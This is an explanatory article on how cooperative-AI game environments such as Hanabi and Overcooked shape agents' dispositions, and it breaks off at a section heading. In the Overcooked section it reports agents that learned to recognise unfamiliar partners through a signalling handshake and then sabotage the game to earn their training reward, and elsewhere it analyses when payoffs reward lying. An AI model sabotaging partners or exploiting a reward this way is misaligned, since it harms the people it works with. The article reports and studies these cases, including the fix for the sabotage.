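# Game environments in cooperative AI research and the dispositions they reward

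## How a game's rules decide which social skills pay

Cooperative AI is artificial intelligence research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out its agenda. Much of the experimental work takes place in games, because a game lets the researcher specify who the players are, what each can see and do, and what each gets at the end, all of which stay vague in ordinary life. An environment, or testbed, is a game or simulation in which researchers train or test agents, meaning programs that observe and act. It becomes a benchmark once researchers attach a fixed procedure and a score for comparing systems. Demand for testbeds is growing, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists them among its four priority areas.

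The choice of game matters because a social skill such as lying can be very useful under one set of payoffs and useless under another.

### One lie in three games

Game theorists sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, any gain for one player is an equal combined loss for the others. In a mixed-motive game, interests partly agree and partly conflict, so joint gains are possible, but a player may be tempted to act in a way that prevents them.

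In a two-player game, a Sender and a Receiver simultaneously choose to go North or South. Before they choose, the Sender may announce where it will go. Economists call this announcement cheap talk because it is not binding and does not directly affect payoffs. Each cell below gives the Sender's payoff first.

Common-interest game:

| | Receiver goes North | Receiver goes South |
|---|---|---|
| Sender goes North | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
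| Sender goes South | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Zero-sum game:

| | Receiver goes North | Receiver goes South |
|---|---|---|
| Sender goes North | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Sender goes South | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Mixed-motive game:

| | Receiver goes North | Receiver goes South |
|---|---|---|
| Sender goes North | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Sender goes South | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In all three games, the Receiver does best by going wherever the Sender goes. Suppose the Sender announces North but goes South, and the Receiver believes the announcement. In the common-interest game, the Sender gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by being honest. In the zero-sum game, it gets 1 instead of −1. In the mixed-motive game, it gets 3 instead of 2, and the Receiver loses 2. The mixed-motive table differs from the common-interest table only in the Sender's 3, which is enough to make the lie benefit the Sender.

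All of this assumes that the Receiver believes what it hears. A rational Receiver would first look at the Sender's payoffs. In the mixed-motive game, the Sender does better by going South whatever the Receiver does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the Receiver goes North, and 1 instead of 0 if the Receiver goes South. The Receiver therefore ignores the announcement and also goes South, so each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, defines as a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If both went North instead, each would get 2. This would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The Sender would like the Receiver to believe a promise to go North, but the Receiver has no reason to, because the Sender would gain by breaking it.

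### Why talk is worthless in a duel and useful in a crowd

Between two rational players in a zero-sum game, cheap talk achieves nothing at all. If a message changed the Receiver's behaviour in a way that helped the Sender, it would by definition hurt the Receiver, who could do better by ignoring it. If it helped the Receiver, the Sender would not send it. In the zero-sum table above, the players end up choosing North or South at random with equal chances, each expecting 0, with or without the announcement. (A poker bluff is a different matter, since a bet puts money at risk and the bluffer holds cards that the opponent cannot see.)

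This result depends on the players being rational. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) analyses a similar zero-sum game, in which sending a message does not itself affect the payoffs, and finds that between fully rational players the message again carries no information and fools no one. The paper then adds players who follow simple rules, some who believe every message and some who assume the opposite of whatever they hear. Lying now benefits a sophisticated Sender, whose best message is the one that fools whichever kind of simple Receiver is more common. How much a game rewards deception therefore depends on who else is playing as well as on the payoffs, and a designer who fills a game with credulous partners rewards deception even where it would fail against fully rational players.

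Adding a third player to a zero-sum game can give players a reason to communicate, even if everyone is rational. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) describes a game called Matching, in which three players each pick one of two actions. If all three pick the same action, each gets 1/3. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. The payoffs always add up to the same total, so nobody gains except at another's expense. Yet if one player keeps repeating the same action, the other two can agree to take the opposite one and raise their payoffs from 1/3 to 1/2 each.

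The agreement needs trust, though, because a player who switches alone becomes the odd one out and gets 0, while staying put is never worse than switching. Hughes and colleagues found that standard learning agents, unless they started at the alliance, learned to copy the stubborn player and got 1/3 each. The problem is common, at least among simple games. In a random sample of 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two actions, 54% allowed a stubborn player to put the other two in a dilemma over whether to ally. Adding a way to sign contracts let the learners form alliances.

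### The five parts of an environment

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built from language models, divides a game into players, strategies, payoffs and information. Dividing it instead into payoffs, information, communication channel, partners and score is more useful for asking what agents learn from an environment. Changing any one of these five in the mixed-motive game changes what the Sender should do.

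If the Sender's payoff for cheating a Receiver who goes North falls from 3 to 1, the Sender no longer has a reason to cheat, and an honest announcement becomes believable. Information is what each player can observe. If the Receiver can see where the Sender went before choosing, the Sender goes North and needs no announcement. The communication channel determines what players can say and whether it binds them. If players could make enforceable promises, both would get their 2. Partners also matter. A Sender can cheat a Receiver with no memory every day, but a Receiver who meets the same Sender daily and remembers being cheated will go South from then on, so the Sender gains 1 once and loses 1 on every later day.

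The score a researcher reports at the end can differ from the players' payoffs, so the same play can be ranked differently. A Sender who lies successfully (3) beats an honest one who goes North (2) if each is ranked by its own payoff. But researchers may instead score social welfare, which measures how well all players do together. Two common versions are the sum of the payoffs and their product, with the product usually calculated from each player's gain over what they would get without an agreement. Honesty wins 4 to 3 by the sum and, if the no-agreement payoff is 0, 4 to 0 by the product.

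### Four capabilities and the games that need them

Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that cooperation draws on, and illustrate them with small games of their own.

The first is understanding, which means predicting what actions lead to and what other players believe, want and will do. In the paper's example, two researchers choose what to work on. One has a favourite problem, while the other is happy with either as long as they work together. If the second does not know the first one's preference, they may end up working apart, which leaves both worse off.

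Players can understand a game's payoffs and still fail to cooperate. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone does worse than one who settles for a hare, so both may choose hare out of caution. Communication helps because a hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag, since the other will hunt it too.

In some games talk is not enough, and players need commitment, the ability to make credible promises or threats. In Dafoe and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. Each player is better off defecting whatever the other says or does, so in a single round talk cannot persuade a rational player to cooperate. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does would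 solve the problem.

Institutions, the fourth capability, are the norms, rules and authorities that change the game, for instance by making it repeat, giving each player a reputation or punishing defectors. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* points out that many such capabilities are dual-use. Environment designers can expect an agent to learn only the skills that its game rewards. In a common-interest game, for example, no agent has a reason to learn to make credible promises to a suspicious rival.

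### How agents learn, and from whom

Many agents in this research learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of the game, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the expected total of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The partner's payoff influences what the agent learns only if the designer has added it to the reward or if the partner's reactions affect the agent's own later rewards.

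In self-play, researchers train or test an agent with copies of itself, which are easy partners to obtain. But the copies may settle on conventions, shared but arbitrary rules for interpreting or coordinating actions, that no other agents follow. Suppose that one pair of agents learns to meet in the North in the common-interest game above, and another pair learns to meet in the South. In self-play, the first pair earns 2 and the second earns 1. If an agent from the first pair plays with one from the second, both get 0.

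Cross-play means testing agents with partners they did not train with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) justifies this test by arguing that if separate training runs of the same method cannot coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with agents from a different method, let alone with people. The results go into a cross-play matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the joint return when agent i plays with agent j. Self-play scores lie on the diagonal and cross-play scores off it. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses this matrix to work out which conventions a population of agents has learned.

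A gap between how agents score with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs is common enough to worry about, but not inevitable. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what an agent can do, and a disposition, which many papers call a "propensity", is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the two with different formulas. More of a capability is always better, so the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the odds change around b, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from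 0 to 1. A disposition can be too weak or too strong, as when an investor fails by avoiding all risk or by being reckless, so the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the result. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely when it falls between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push language models towards one extreme or the other on four traits, such as risk aversion. Dispositions estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held out from it, and dispositions and capabilities together predicted better than either alone. Cooperativeness was not among the four traits, but it is one of the 28 in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which treats cooperativeness, competitiveness and Machiavellianism as separate dispositions. An agent can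 be both highly cooperative and highly competitive, as a good player in a team sport is. The battery's release includes test questions and scoring rules but no measurements of any AI system.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* warns against confusing cooperativeness with pure altruism, since other players can easily take advantage of an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The technical term for this weakness is exploitability, which is how much another player can gain by deviating against an agent that does not adapt.

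Games differ in how much they reveal about an agent's dispositions. If an agent never lies in a common-interest game, we learn very little about its honesty, because lying would only have lowered its score. Testing honesty requires a game in which the agent can lie and would gain by it.

### Three routes from a game to a disposition

A game's rules shape an agent's social skills most directly through training, because an agent trained on a game's reward learns to do what the reward favours. Baumann's experiments show that changing the payoffs can change what agents learn. Pairs of simple learners played Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt for 4,000 episodes, each starting with a 25% chance of cooperating. Left to themselves, they learned to defect. When Baumann added a planning agent that could give extra rewards and punishments to maximise the players' total payoff, they learned to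 cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off, but in others cooperation needed continued intervention. These games are tiny, but researchers now train language models on games too. Hao and colleagues describe SPIRAL, in which language models improve by playing zero-sum language games against each other.

A game can also shape agents that never trained on it, if developers use it to select among models. A developer keeps the model with the best score, along with whatever habits produced that score. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) compared five agents that had learned a cooperative card game by self-play. The agent that did best with unfamiliar, rule-based partners did not have the highest self-play score, so a developer choosing by self-play would have discarded it.

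A game's rules act most slowly through researchers, who work on what the score measures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports an argument that a single dominant benchmark favours methods already suited to its quirks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) says that benchmarks create "path dependencies" that reinforce some research goals and stifle others, and *Position* (2026) repeats the charge that benchmarking is an "epistemic monoculture". These papers concern machine learning in general. They make it plausible that a popular game influences which social skills researchers try to improve, but they do not measure any effect on agents' dispositions.

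### The case for moving beyond two-player zero-sum games

Dafoe and colleagues think this kind of steering has already happened. Many of the most famous successes in multi-agent AI came in games of pure conflict between two sides, including chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. When they sorted papers by keyword, they found that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They admit that keywords are a rough proxy, but the gap is large.

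Researchers had good reasons to prefer two-player zero-sum games. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, and a computer can find it efficiently when the game is written out as a payoff table. But these games are poorly suited to teaching cooperation, because a player with a safe strategy has no need to adapt to anyone, and the two players have no joint gain to find.

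Dafoe and colleagues add that games of pure conflict are rare. If games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, two players with two moves each can face 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because real situations are not a random sample of possible games. They also believe that pure conflict is rare in the real world, which is the claim that matters, but they offer no count. A stronger argument is that problems of trust, deception and commitment arise when interests are mixed, so researchers who avoid mixed motives will not learn to deal with them. The older work is still useful, because counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker research, has since improved play in mixed-motive games.

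Hughes and colleagues explain that moving from zero-sum to mixed-interest games makes methods hard to compare, because there is no agreed measure of who played well. Common-interest games avoid this problem because the shared reward can serve as everyone's score. By 2020, researchers were already turning to them, with Hanabi as a leading example.

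## Hanabi: inferring what a partner knows

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a benchmark centred on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. Hanabi is a common-interest game, so the players' main problem is understanding each other.

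### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Two to five players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card.

To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and a discard or a finished stack restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not come next on its stack. The game ends when the team finishes all five stacks or loses its last life. If the deck runs out first, each player takes one more turn before the game ends.

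The team scores one point per card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives gets 0, but many researchers let it keep its points, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team has 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a number, so players need to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

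### One hint, step by step

Suppose Ann and Ben are playing, the red stack has reached 2, and the other stacks are empty. Ben holds a red 3, his only red card and only 3, and Ann wants him to play it.

If Ann says "red", Ben learns that this card is red and the rest are not. Two of the ten red cards are already on the table. If Ben cannot see any others, his card could be any of the remaining eight: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s or the 5. Only a 3 would be playable, so the chance that he has one is 2/8, or 25%. Saying "3" would be even less useful, because only two of the ten 3s are red. Both hints would make Ben certain, but they would use two tokens.

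Ben can do better by asking why Ann said "red". She can see the card and knows that hints are scarce, so she probably would not use one on a card that he cannot use. He therefore plays it without needing a second hint.

But Ben could have reached the same conclusion without thinking about Ann. If they had agreed beforehand that a hint pointing to exactly one card means "play it", he would only need to remember the rule. Someone watching the game could not tell whether he had reasoned about Ann or followed the rule.

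Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. In Bard and colleagues' example, one player gives a teammate a hint about a 2 that is not yet playable, because nobody has played the 1 of its colour. The teammate is likely to take the hint as a signal to play the 2. A third player, whose turn comes in between, sees that this would be a mistake and infers that the hint makes sense only if they hold the missing 1 themselves. They play it, and the teammate can then play the 2, so the team plays two cards using one hint token.

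### What self-play rewards

Self-play rewards a pair of agents for every extra point, whether or not anyone else could follow their play, so agents often learn private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play the first card from the left". This code works as well as a more sensible convention, as long as the partner knows it.

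Some of the best scores in Bard and colleagues' comparison came from programs that used handwritten codes for hints. HatBot, a program for five players, gives a number to each possible recommendation, such as "play your first card". The hinter chooses a recommendation for each of the other four players, adds up the numbers and picks a hint that stands for the total (the sum wraps around, like hours on a clock). Each listener can see the other three listeners' hands, so they can subtract those players' numbers from the total to find their own. The hinter can therefore instruct four players with one hint, whose literal meaning hardly matters. WTFWThat, a program that uses a similar method, averaged 24.89 out of 25 with five players.

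The learning agents of 2019 did much worse with five players than with two. In five-player games, an agent named ACHA averaged 16.80 after 20 billion steps of training, and Rainbow averaged 15.26 after 100 million. In two-player games, they averaged 22.73 and 20.64. The best two-player result was 23.92, from an agent that explicitly tracks what everyone can work out about the cards.

Bard and colleagues then mixed agents from separate training runs. In two-player games, each agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself but much lower with a different agent, and some scored almost nothing with any unfamiliar partner. The agents used hints in incompatible ways. For example, one used colour hints to say that its teammate could discard the fourth card, while another used them to say which card to play.

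### How other-play removes arbitrary codes

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* offers a training method that makes many of these codes useless. It starts from a game in which two strangers choose among ten levers and win only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score perfectly with copies of themselves, but two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only 1/9 of the time, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one whose reward differs from the others.

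Ordinary self-play trains policies π¹ and π² to maximise the team's expected score, J(π¹, π²). Other-play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine identical levers. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours, so one player's blue may be the other player's green. Players can then no longer rely on a rule such as "blue means play your first card", but they can still use one that doesn't depend on colour, such as "a hint that points to one card means play it".

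The paper's basic self-play agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play, when paired with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the cross-play average to 15.32 and left the self-play average almost unchanged. Adding a side task, in which agents learned to predict whether their cards were playable, raised the cross-play average to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, keeping their points even if they lost all their lives. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in the random seed. Cross-play scores among similarly trained agents can therefore badly overstate how well an agent will play with people.

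Other-play also blocks only codes that depend on the symmetries the designer lists. One agent still learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one a level below, and get competitive results without a list of symmetries.

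### Playing with people and their imitators

A more direct approach is to learn from human play. For *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), Kantack built a model of a human player from 376 of the author's own decisions and trained an agent to complement it. The agent won a contest in which it played with 21 unfamiliar human partners, averaging 16.5 points. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents that learned from human data outscored human experts when each played with a varied group of strangers. The experts, who had all played for more than 500 hours, still outscored the agents when paired with other experts.

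Human trials are expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) replaces people with "human proxies", programs that imitate human players. For the two-player game, the researchers first trained a program to copy the moves in 101,096 games from the website hanab.live. The copies were brittle, and pairs of them lost all their lives in 11–18% of games. The researchers then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for drifting from human moves. They keep the proxies on a server so nobody can train against them, and give each entrant 1,000 test games.

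These are the main two-player results from the launch. A team that lost all its lives scored 0.

| Agent | Mean score with proxies | Median |
|---|---:|---:|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to partner a copy of human players | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions described | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

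The winner, off-belief learning, used no human data. Its first level learns to interpret past moves as if a random player had made them, so it infers little beyond the literal content of the hints. Each higher level learns to interpret moves as if the level below had made them. The challenge used level 4. Other-play's median is much higher than its mean because many of its games went well and others scored zero.

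DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games, so its scores are less certain. It did better with three players, scoring 14.62, the highest of any entrant, although off-belief learning did not take part. The proxies imitate a particular community, because all their training games follow the conventions that players learn on hanab.live. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies with people.

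### Language models as partners

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The best, which included o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points. These are all 2025 models, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. In cross-play, a team of o4-minis with one Grok-3-mini scored between those averages. Self-play agents in earlier research had done far worse with each other than with copies of themselves. Language models may avoid this drop because they start from similar ideas about what a hint means, but one pair of models is not much evidence. Ramesh and colleagues also let failed teams keep their points, which reduces the penalty for the kind of failure that unfamiliar partners cause. DeepSeek-R1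 scored 14.2 in their two-player self-play games, compared with 5.43 with Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies, where failed games counted as 0.

Newer models can still fail to coordinate when they have no shared convention. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a small game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess scores 10 for the pair and a wrong one scores −10. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, or give up 5 to show Bob the animal. If they have not agreed on what the light means, guessing from it scores 0 on average, while showing Bob the animal guarantees 5. Yet Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, after writing in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog and called this the natural convention.

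Stronger models were not reliably better, and two small ones found the safe solution that several larger ones missed. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the agents consistently choose the safe option, much as other-play does through training. In a cut-down version of Hanabi, most failures again came from mismatched assumptions. Some receivers assumed that every hinted card would eventually be playable, but their partners did not follow this rule when giving hints.

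### Theory of mind or memorised convention?

Bard and colleagues base their case for theory of mind mainly on how people learn the game. Beginners hint at playable cards in their first game, before anyone has taught them a code, and their teammates confidently play cards they can only partly identify. Written guides to advanced play also explain conventions by what each player will believe. This is good evidence about human beginners, but it does not show that a high-scoring agent reasons the same way. HatBot uses arithmetic and a shared codebook, and does not need to guess why anyone gave a hint.

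An agent that tracks beliefs can still fail if it assumes the wrong partner. SmartBot, another hand-written program, tracks what its teammates know, assuming they are also SmartBots. When Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA, it crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot assumed nobody would make.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how far players go beyond the literal content of hints. For each card played, the researchers calculate the chance that it will fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate. Ben's red card had a 75% chance of failing. If plays like his never failed, the gap for them would be 75 percentage points.

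Pairs of humans on hanab.live had a predicted failure rate of 31.4% and an actual rate of 5.3%, a gap of about 26 points. The gap was 16.4 points for people playing with AI partners and −0.6 for pairs of simple rule-based agents, which mostly played cards that were certain to succeed. Although people took similar literal risks with three different AIs, they failed 34.4% of the time with one that gave hints without considering intent, and 14.4% and 17.6% of the time with two that chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person.

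A positive gap suggests that the partner's choice of hint carried extra information, but it does not show how the receiver used that information. Fukushima and colleagues found that a receiver with a fixed rule, "play the card that the hint points to", reached a gap of 15.5 points with a partner who hinted at playable cards. That is almost as large as the gap for people with AI partners, and the rule requires no theory of mind.

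*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examines which conventions people and agents use. Where both relied on conventions to a similar degree, humans were not significantly closer to level 5 of off-belief learning than to level 2. Agents that had never seen a human game developed much the same conventions, so these are probably not arbitrary. The human advantage was concentrated in hints about one card that prompt the player to play a different one. Agents at every level failed to learn to use these hints as people do. The hanab.live community publishes and teaches its conventions, so memorisation could explain much of this difference. Humans still scored lower, averaging 18.52 against 24.16 for level 5.

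Scores also depend on how well models keep track of past hints. When Ramesh and colleagues made language models do this themselves, instead of giving them the deductions, o3 lost about 1.2 points, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 3.7. Asking about beliefs directly is one way to separate these skills. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) prompts models to write down why a teammate gave a hint and what the receiver of their own hint will think. But *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* warns that an agent may know what its cards are and still fail to use this knowledge to play well.

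On balance, a high self-play score in Hanabi is weak evidence of theory of mind, and a high score with partners who share a well-known convention is only somewhat better. Bard and colleagues originally proposed a stronger test, in which an agent watches ten games between unfamiliar players and then joins their team, repeating this with many different teams. A single memorised convention would help it little. None of the agents Bard and colleagues tested used such sample games.

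### What Hanabi never asks for

Hanabi is a common-interest game, so no player gains by lying. The rules allow no cheap talk and no false hints, since a player giving a hint must point out every matching card. Players can still mislead each other, and the finesse depends on their doing so, but the misled player shares the benefit.

Players also never need to question whether a teammate is on their side. Ben's reasoning about the red card works only because Ann wants him to succeed. If she gained from his mistakes, the same reasoning would make him easy to fool. An agent that has played only Hanabi has therefore had every reason to assume good faith without checking for it.

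Hanabi rewards modeling what others believe, and Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that getting better at this could help with manipulation. A survey in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), raises the same concern about deception. A Hanabi score does not show whether an agent would use the skill to manipulate or deceive.

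## Overcooked: adapting to a partner's actions

Overcooked is a cooking video game in which two chefs share a kitchen. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version to test how well agents work with people. Like Hanabi, Overcooked is a common-interest game, but both players can see the whole kitchen, so they need to work out what their partner will do rather than what their partner knows.

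### The kitchen and its layouts

At each time step, a chef can move one square, stand still or interact with whatever it is facing. To serve a soup, the chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both chefs 20 points, whoever did the work. Carroll and colleagues added up the points over 400 steps.

"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" introduces five Overcooked layouts. In Cramped Room, the chefs easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one chef is better placed to fetch onions and the other to deliver soup. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, so the chefs collide if they go around it in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can make and serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter, and passing onions across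 the counter is faster than carrying them around.

Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to work worse in Overcooked than in zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, an agent that assumes its opponent will play perfectly does better than expected when the opponent makes a mistake. In one of their examples, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a common-interest game, the partner's mistakes hurt the agent too. In the matching example, the agent makes a move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner chooses badly and both get 1.

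### Self-play agents meet people

To test this, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people on each layout. They split the games into two sets and trained a separate program on each to imitate the human moves. One program served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a person in the tests, so that no agent had an unfair advantage from practising with the test partner.

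The researchers then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a small population of other agents, and "human-aware" agents trained with the first human copy. The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves, but with the test copy they struggled to match even a program that only imitated people. The human-aware agents did much better.

Part of the self-play agents' drop was unavoidable, because a slow partner limits what any team can score. The researchers also trained an agent with the test copy itself to estimate the best achievable score. The self-play agents scored far below that agent, so the partner's slowness explains only part of the drop.

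Sixty people recruited online then played all five layouts, each with one type of agent. The human-aware agents scored higher than the others on three layouts and about the same as the best of them on two. Their overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but smaller than in the simulation. That result excludes 41 games, which the researchers removed, some because the recordings were broken and others because the participants ignored the task and got in the agent's way, apparently to test it. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

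Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept trying to take the same route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it. People learned to keep out of the way, but the human copy could not. Training with the copies helped less in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because they were also poor models of people in those layouts.

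In the Coordination Ring layout, self-play agents kept colliding with people until the person gave way, while human-aware agents sometimes led and sometimes followed. A patient human partner can hide much of this difference, so a team's score does not show who adapted.

### Training with a pool of partners

Later researchers tried to train varied partners without collecting human games. A popular method is fictitious co-play. Researchers first train many pairs of agents separately by self-play, so that different pairs settle on different conventions. They keep each finished agent and two earlier versions of it, which act as less skilled partners. They then train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. No single convention works with all of them, so the new agent does best by watching what its partner does and responding.

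The pool only helps if its members differ in ways that affect coordination. Two agents may take different routes to the same pot and still work together perfectly. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore looked for incompatible conventions by rewarding each new agent for scoring well with itself and badly with the agents already in the pool.

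Some agents learned to sabotage strangers because the training reward now favoured it, although the kitchen's rules had not changed. An agent might start by putting a plate in an odd place as a signal, which a copy of itself would answer by picking the plate up. If the partner did not, the agent could tell it was playing with a stranger and earn its training reward by ruining the game.

Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by starting some training games with a mixture of moves from self-play and from play with strangers. These games switched to self-play at a random moment, and the agent earned its reward for doing well from then on. A failed handshake was therefore no longer a sign that sabotage would be rewarded. They saw the effect in a simpler game, in which two players try to land on the same spot on a line. The fix reduced the share of games with strangers that ended because a player stepped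 off the line from 16% to zero.

In a later test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, an agent trained on the improved pool averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for one trained on the pool with saboteurs and 2.08 for one trained by ordinary self-play. People paired with a human expert averaged 3.25.

### When the partner wants a different soup

Every agent in these pools learned to maximise the game's score with at least some partner, but people may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the chefs can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Every agent in the fictitious co-play pool learned to make only onion soup, so the final agent never practised with anyone who wanted tomatoes. When a person started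 a tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless.

Yu and colleagues add partners with hidden preferences to the pool. They list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and give each event a random weight. A partner's hidden reward is

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on record which events happen and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights. A large positive weight on picking up tomatoes produces a partner that likes tomatoes. Each such partner learns to maximise R_w while playing with an agent that maximises the ordinary score. The researchers keep the partners that behave most differently, add others that simply pursue the score, and train the final agent with the whole pool.

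The method made a large difference with partners that had strong preferences. When a scripted partner kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the fictitious co-play agent scored 15.6 and the new agent scored 277.9. The improvement was small when the partners were programs that copied human play in onion-only kitchens. Yu and colleagues argue that these programs capture only a narrow range of what people do.

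A study also paired the agents with 60 volunteers. In Distant Tomato, the new agent correctly added an average of 1.41 tomatoes to pots that already held some, while none of the three other agents ever did. It still put the wrong ingredient in such pots 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 for fictitious co-play. When the volunteers played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, they clearly preferred the new one.

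However, the method can only produce preferences about events that the designers thought to list. Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed human strategy has some hidden reward that can account for it, but Carroll and colleagues had already seen people change their strategies during a game.

The final agent is still trained on the game's score. It learns to help with tomato soup because adding onions would waste the pot, and its reward does not include the partner's wishes. If it could score higher by ignoring the partner and making onion soup in another pot, training would push it to do that.

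### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

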